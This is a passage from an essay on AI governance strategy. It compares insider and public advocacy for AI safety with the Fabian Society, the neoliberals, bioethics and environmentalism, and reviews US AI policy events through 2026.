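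Hayek and the Fabians also differed over practical detail. In Vaughan's summary, Hayek held that steadfast ideologues gain influence over the long run and practical people who worry about today's problems lose it. But the clearest case of Fabian influence on legislation, the London education Act of 1903, depended on practical work, down to the wording of amendments. Hayek's praise of utopian socialists doesn't fit the Fabians well either. In a passage Alexander quotes, Pease complained that until 1890 the public had regarded socialism as "insurrectionary, dogmatic, Utopian, and almost incomprehensible", and credited *Fabian Essays* with putting the case in plain language.

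Vaughan overstates the contrast when he says that the Fabians founded the Labour Party, since they played only a small part in its founding. The neoliberals were also less detached from parties than their advice suggests. Harris came from the Conservatives, and neoliberal ideas reached government through one party in each country. Still, people working on AI governance can't follow both examples. If Hayek was right, the most talented people among them should write books and train students and leave the current bill to others, whereas Webb's approach would have some of them drafting amendments to it.

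### Who paid

Muehlhauser checked the usual story of the neoliberals against histories by both supporters and critics. He found it roughly accurate but thought it left out a good deal of luck and, most importantly, the support of big business. Neoliberal policies tend to benefit large companies and wealthy people, who have the means to promote ideas that suit them and have done so aggressively, especially since the 1970s. He thought this might be the biggest reason for the neoliberals' success. If so, the same methods may work less well for a movement whose ideas don't financially benefit such powerful groups.

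Muehlhauser reached this view by skimming secondary works, and the ones he cites for it are mostly critical of neoliberalism. But Vaughan's more admiring account supports him. When Hayek moved to the University of Chicago in 1950, an outside foundation paid his salary. Donors endowed professorships for senior free-market economists across America and supported younger ones who could not get ordinary posts. The Institute of Economic Affairs had 250 major corporate supporters by 1987. Vaughan thinks business support was probably crucial in the United States, where opposition to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal had stirred companies to act.

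Business money can't explain everything, since Hayek had worked out his strategy and gathered his scholars long before the 1970s. Money could spread the ideas only because someone had already developed them. Even so, the role of business money is a difficult objection for anyone who offers the neoliberals as a model for AI governance. Rules that slow down or restrict AI companies impose costs on some of the richest firms in the world and mostly benefit members of the public, who each gain a little safety and have no particular reason to pay for lobbying. Large philanthropists can fill part of the gap, but they act out of conviction and may change their minds.

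The Fabians are the better precedent in that they had no corporate backers. They did eventually have a powerful interest on their side, the trade unions, which funded the Labour Party and supplied most of its votes. AI governance has no obvious equivalent to the unions.

Rich allies can also harm a movement. Muehlhauser relies on the political scientist Steven Teles for the history of the conservative legal movement in America. The movement's first public-interest law firms depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention favoured their own companies. In 1980 the lawyer Michael Horowitz told conservative donors in a report that the movement relied too much on business and too little on the universities. Several foundations moved their money, and the law firms that followed his advice won far more cases in the Supreme Court. This history matters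 for AI safety because some of its advocates work for the companies they hope to restrain.

### Cases that went differently

Muehlhauser also studied two fields that stalled. One was cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Companies have preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. The other was molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. The US government later set up a national nanotechnology programme, but it favoured more conventional chemistry and materials science, and Drexler had little part in it.

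Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology courted the general public before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields, who fought back. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed their professional society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The Fabians, by contrast, quoted recognised economists in *Facts for Socialists*. Muehlhauser does not conclude that respect for established experts made the difference. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have failed to grow because their central claims are doubtful, in which case showing experts more respect would not have helped much.

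Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely, and it is a more encouraging case. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, foundations and other funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on research centres, fellowships and courses. When American courts and government commissions then needed advice on medical ethics, the new bioethicists were ready to give it, and they shaped early laws that still matter. In the passages Muehlhauser quotes, the historian Robert Baker explains that this happened in the United States because the American Medical Association had stopped making authoritative statements on ethics, so officials looked elsewhere. European doctors faced the same new technologies but had kept their authority, and European bioethicists remained second-tier advisers. Since the subject was roughly the same in both places, the comparison suggests that a small group of experts gains influence where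 nobody with more standing wants to give advice.

American environmentalism grew differently, with broad public support. The share of people who told Gallup that air and water pollution was among the problems most in need of government attention rose from 17 per cent in 1965 to 53 per cent in 1970. That year some 12,000 local events marked the first Earth Day. Foundations gave most of the new organisations start-up money, but the largest came to depend on individuals and small donors. The Sierra Club's membership rose from 16,500 in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. The movement grew even though its demands often hurt big business.

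Environmentalists planned surprisingly little of their legal success. Senator Henry Jackson devised the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and Muehlhauser found that the major environmental groups played almost no part in it. A vague clause on environmental impact statements was nearly left out of the bill. Activists noticed only later that the clause let them sue government agencies, and the courts then read it broadly. The activists could use the clause because they already had organisations and lawyers when they noticed it.

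If AI safety lacks a wealthy constituency, environmentalism may be a closer precedent than neoliberalism, and that precedent suggests campaigning publicly. But the AI safety movement has mostly worked through insiders. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the movement's traditional approach as an "inside game" that advocates play from jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, though some have recently turned to protest.

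### The groups nobody studies

All these comparisons share a weakness because people mostly write histories of groups that became important. Suppose a thousand small societies try to change policy, 200 of them publish careful pamphlets and cultivate officials, and one society in fifty succeeds whatever its methods. Four of the 200 will succeed, as will 16 of the other 800. Someone who reads only about those four will find good pamphlets and well-placed friends in every case, and may conclude that these caused the success, although in this example they made no difference. To learn whether the methods help, a researcher would have to know how often groups that used them failed, and nobody has that figure for the Fabians' methods or the neoliberals'.

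Few people looking for lessons in strategy have heard of the Fellowship of the New Life, which grew out of the same meetings as the Fabian Society but never had comparable influence. The two groups had different aims, so this is not a fair test, but it suggests that less successful groups are being overlooked. Muehlhauser partly corrects for this by including two fields that stalled. Yet he too chose cases for which he could find helpful sources, and groups that disappeared early tend to leave few records.

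Vaughan is more cautious than some of the writers who followed him. He warns that nearly all successful movements rewrite their history, and his list of neoliberal tactics comes largely from the neoliberals' own writings, so it has the same limits as Pease's account of the Fabians. He also stresses luck. Drawing on the historian Daniel Stedman Jones, he notes that Labour might have recovered in the 1980s under a moderate leader such as Denis Healey, or if there had been no Falklands War. He accepts that tactics from the 1940s may not work today. Even if they do, AI governance may not have forty years for them to take effect.

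Vaughan also warns about how success affected the neoliberals. Governments that professed to believe in free markets rescued banks from their own bad investments. In Chile, economists trained at the University of Chicago had a programme ready when General Pinochet seized power, and the neoliberals' association with his dictatorship lastingly damaged their reputation. Vaughan also worries that utopian language made some of them indifferent to evidence. He quotes John Blundell, who led the Institute of Economic Affairs, as saying that he would be for freedom even if prosperity came with socialism. Vaughan therefore treats the history as a source of ideas, and asks readers to test each idea with arguments that don't rely on precedent.

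## What AI policy so far shows about insider influence

AI governance groups have already tried methods that resemble permeation, so their record can be compared with the historical cases. They have mostly followed an insider strategy, seeking change through officials, advisers, experts and company staff. The journalists and analysts who describe this work do not compare it with the Fabians', so the parallel is an inference from what the AI groups and the Fabians did.

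### Paid advisers in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes the closest parallel to the Fabian Society. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows and gave much more to think tanks, including $97 million to a technology policy centre at Georgetown University between 2019 and 2021.

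This looks like a modest version of Cole's dream of a trained Fabian beside every minister. Some of the work was also as discreet as the Fabians'. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about forty congressional staff and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not yet final.

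Fabians, however, joined a society with a declared aim, whereas Horizon told Politico that it had no particular policy goals and did not screen fellows for their views on long-term risk. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though candidates need not hold any particular worldview. If Horizon's description is right, its fellows resemble graduates of the London School of Economics more than they resemble Webb.

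Critics objected to the network's money as well as its ideas. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network would push Congress towards a licensing system that entrenched the largest companies and would distract it from harms AI was already causing. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Muehlhauser, who wrote the case studies of field growth, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and that regulation would burden large developers most. Still, these critics could cite grants and investments, whereas the Fabians' critics had to infer influence from lists of members.

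The fellows were well placed, but Congress did not pass a licensing law. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan as saying that there was still no federal law governing how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems. Advocates also failed in California, where AI companies fought a fairly mild safety bill in 2024 and the governor vetoed it.

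The evidence of insider influence is stronger for some government decisions. Transformer credits insiders with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the creation of Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act, but adds that these successes proved fragile. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Webb had persuaded a Conservative government to adopt a schools policy, whereas the Trump administration treated the AI insiders' close work with the Biden administration as a reason to distrust them.

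### What happened to the institutions

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the institute's first director left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

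Placing people in government can leave behind a useful office and still make those people unwelcome there. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI and lost the post within days, after unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them about the appointment. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials may have soured its relations with Trump's advisers.

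The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and it did much of the early academic work on AI risk. The university's philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Its former researchers carried on elsewhere, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there, had already become independent. Unlike the London School of Economics, which its trustees made an independent institution, the Oxford institute depended on its host, and neither its reputation nor its donors could save it once the host no longer wanted it.

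### What moved policy in 2026

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Sixteen months into the same presidency, Trump signed an order setting up government tests of new models. The events in between give some idea of what caused the change.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. By early May the White House was considering reviews of models before release, and one of its senior economic advisers compared the idea to drug approval. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026)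 attributes the retreat to lobbying by industry leaders. On 2 June Trump signed a version that asked companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shorter review period as the AI industry's latest victory. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, considered the order a fairly major win for the administration's safety-minded officials, although he thought it was a mistake. Both views have a point, since the order shortened the review but did not eliminate it.

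Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* (2026) argues that the models' capabilities mattered more than anything the opponents of regulation could do. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise attributes the order mainly to policymakers' fear of new models. The timing supports both accounts. Safety advocates had been making the same arguments for testing for years, and this administration had rejected it before the models changed in April 2026.

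Personnel mattered too, though perhaps less. The Week's *AI* (2026) summarises a report in The Verge that names three causes: Mythos, new rules in other countries, and the departure in March of David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI. But Sacks helped delay the order in May, after he had left that post. Access to the president mattered more than the job title, and wealthy opponents of regulation had plenty of access.

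Earlier insider work probably affected the policy's form more than its timing. Most leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order largely extended an existing practice to more agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. This fits Friedman's idea of keeping alternatives available until a crisis. It is hard to say what would have happened without the safety institute, because security agencies frightened by Mythos might have demanded early access anyway.

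The order also left out the risks that most worry AI safety advocates. It covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons or people losing control of AI systems. Officials had their own reasons for adopting a procedure that safety advocates favoured.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable. Access returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) calls the decision arbitrary. It says the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, and that the motive could have been safety or hostility to Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since February. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the government's request and waited for approval to launch it widely.

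Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing, even though the June order disclaims it. The administration finished the detailed rules in August but kept them secret, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that outsiders still did not know which models the rules covered. Some insiders had wanted licensing in 2023, but few of them had asked for licensing without a statute or published standards. Simply comparing their old proposals with the new practice would therefore give them too much credit, as admirers of the Fabians do with the demands of 1887.

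Company staff and executives have since asked for more government action. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

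Raji had made much the same complaint about licensing in 2023, from a very different political position. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford compliance better than a new rival can. The rules may still be good, and a power to block training would fall first on companies like Anthropic. But companies are weaker allies when people can suspect them of supporting rules out of self-interest. Webb didn't have this problem when he argued for public control of the schools, because he didn't own one.

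AI safety insiders also helped create the industry they now want to restrain. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) says that Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. It quotes the researcher Daniel Filan, who said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Any estimate of the movement's counterfactual influence has to include this effect, which may be larger than the effect of all the fellowships combined.

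### Openness, credibility and the public

Some advocates conclude that the movement has been too discreet. Gabriel Alfour designed the Direct Institutional Plan for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticizes other plans for working "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Alfour says experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. ControlAI then briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour thinks most politicians haven't heard about the danger and are easy to persuade once someone explains it plainly.

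A reader of the essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The other supporters sat in the House of Lords or the devolved assemblies. The reader also found that only one of the five MPs they looked up had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour answered that the campaign had also led to two debates in the Lords in January 2026. The signatures refute the claim that politicians cannot bear to hear about extinction, but they are poor evidence that these politicians would vote for a costly law.

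ControlAI's own method is close to permeation, since its staff seek out people who can act, brief them in person and look for something each can do. Alfour objects to advocates who hide their reasons. Fabian history gives some support to each side, since the Fabians ghost-wrote resolutions for Liberals but also published openly socialist tracts.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It proposes a ratio nearer one to one, or even three advocates to each researcher. It argues that another paper adds little because companies already neglect known safety practices, and that officials need to hear a message many times from independent people. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry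 and 12 with civil society. The essay also describes a joint submission by about ten organisations that named no specific risk, although most of them had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI.

The essay acknowledges that its author's organisation would benefit from the change. It also concedes that Mythos may have done more for political awareness than every civil society group combined, at least on cyberattacks. But when the author met ministers' advisers afterwards, they asked whether Mythos was just hype, and the conversation didn't go beyond cybersecurity. The essay concludes that an alarming event changes policy only if officials already understand what it means. Like Tawney, the author worries about officials adopting measures without accepting the reasons for them.

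Others defend the older approach. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, told Transformer that the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both. A broad coalition might campaign about data centres or child safety and drop catastrophic risk. The head of CeSIA partly agrees, saying that international bodies invite the think tank in because it seems serious, and proposes that some groups work inside while others campaign openly. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a more hostile critique, argues that slowing AI down would not make anyone more careful, in which case better advocacy would not help.

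AI safety leaders seem to want more political work. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) collected answers in February from 59 attendees of a private summit on existential risk. They ranked advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy as the areas most in need of significantly more resources, while technical safety research came tenth of fourteen. One reader objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared views and had given them memos to read. The answers also don't settle the dispute over strategy, since someone who wants more resources for "policy" may mean quiet advisers or open campaigners.

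Polls suggest that open appeals to voters and legislators would find a receptive audience. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 86 per cent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But people who agree with a pollster may not care enough to change their vote. Transformer cites a 2025 survey in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI, and reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Meanwhile, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives said it had raised $140 million. Advocates have not yet organised public support as the unions organised Labour's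 voters.

### How much time there is

The Fabians and the neoliberals both took decades to get results. AI risk research was still a new field in 2016, so it has had about ten years. Counting forward from 2016 by the time each older movement took gives a rough idea of when similar results might come.

| Movement and starting date | Result | Years taken | Same interval from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
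| Fabian Society, 1884 | London education Act, 1903 | 19 | 2035 |
| Fabian Society, 1884 | Labour's constitution, 1918 | 34 | 2050 |
| Fabian Society, 1884 | Labour's majority government, 1945 | 61 | 2077 |
| Mont Pelerin Society, 1947 | Thatcher's election, 1979 | 32 | 2048 |

Counted from 2016, AI governance is ten years old, and it compares well with the Fabians and the Institute of Economic Affairs early in their histories. By 1894, ten years after their founding, the Fabians had a successful book and some seats on the London County Council, and a Liberal government had just disappointed them. The Institute was two years old in 1957. AI governance has already seen governments set up testing bodies and the EU pass a major law. The comparison is less favorable if the count starts with the Oxford institute's founding in 2005, which would make the field twenty-one.

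Respondents to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gave the year by which they saw an even chance of AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, and the latest was 2045. All of them therefore expected an even chance of such AI before the field had had as much time as the Mont Pelerin Society had before Thatcher took office. The respondents were attending a summit, however, and people who expect AI to arrive soon are more likely to attend one of that kind. Many AI researchers in a larger 2023 survey gave much later dates for a somewhat different milestone, but AI has progressed rapidly in the three years since.

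If transformative AI is only years away, the slowest parts of both historical models lose most of their value. A student who enters the field now may not hold a senior post in time, and a new school of thought may not reach decision-makers. Webb's success with a government that already wanted an education bill suggests that the quicker parts of permeation still apply. Advocates would do best to have drafts, evidence and contacts ready for the next alarm. The head of CeSIA says the think tank was too slow to make full use of Mythos. Decisions inside a few companies would also matter more, which strengthens the case for approaching their employees.

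Short timelines don't automatically favour a mass movement. British campaigners against the slave trade formed their committee in 1787 and won the Act abolishing it in 1807, and Transformer notes that twenty years would be too slow for anyone who expects powerful AI soon. American concern about pollution grew much faster, tripling in five years. Short timelines are a stronger reason for advocates to be open about their motives than to protest, because officials who adopt a narrow rule without hearing the real reason for it may have no later chance to learn it.

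If transformative AI is decades away, slow field-building becomes more worthwhile, and so does independent scholarship that might show some of today's proposals to be wrong. Ball's worry that acting early could lock in a bad system of regulation also becomes more serious. Advocates would have to work with many governments, so close ties to one party, donor or company would do them more harm. Every confident prediction of imminent disaster that failed would also hurt them. But they would have time to win over a large constituency like the one the unions gave Labour.
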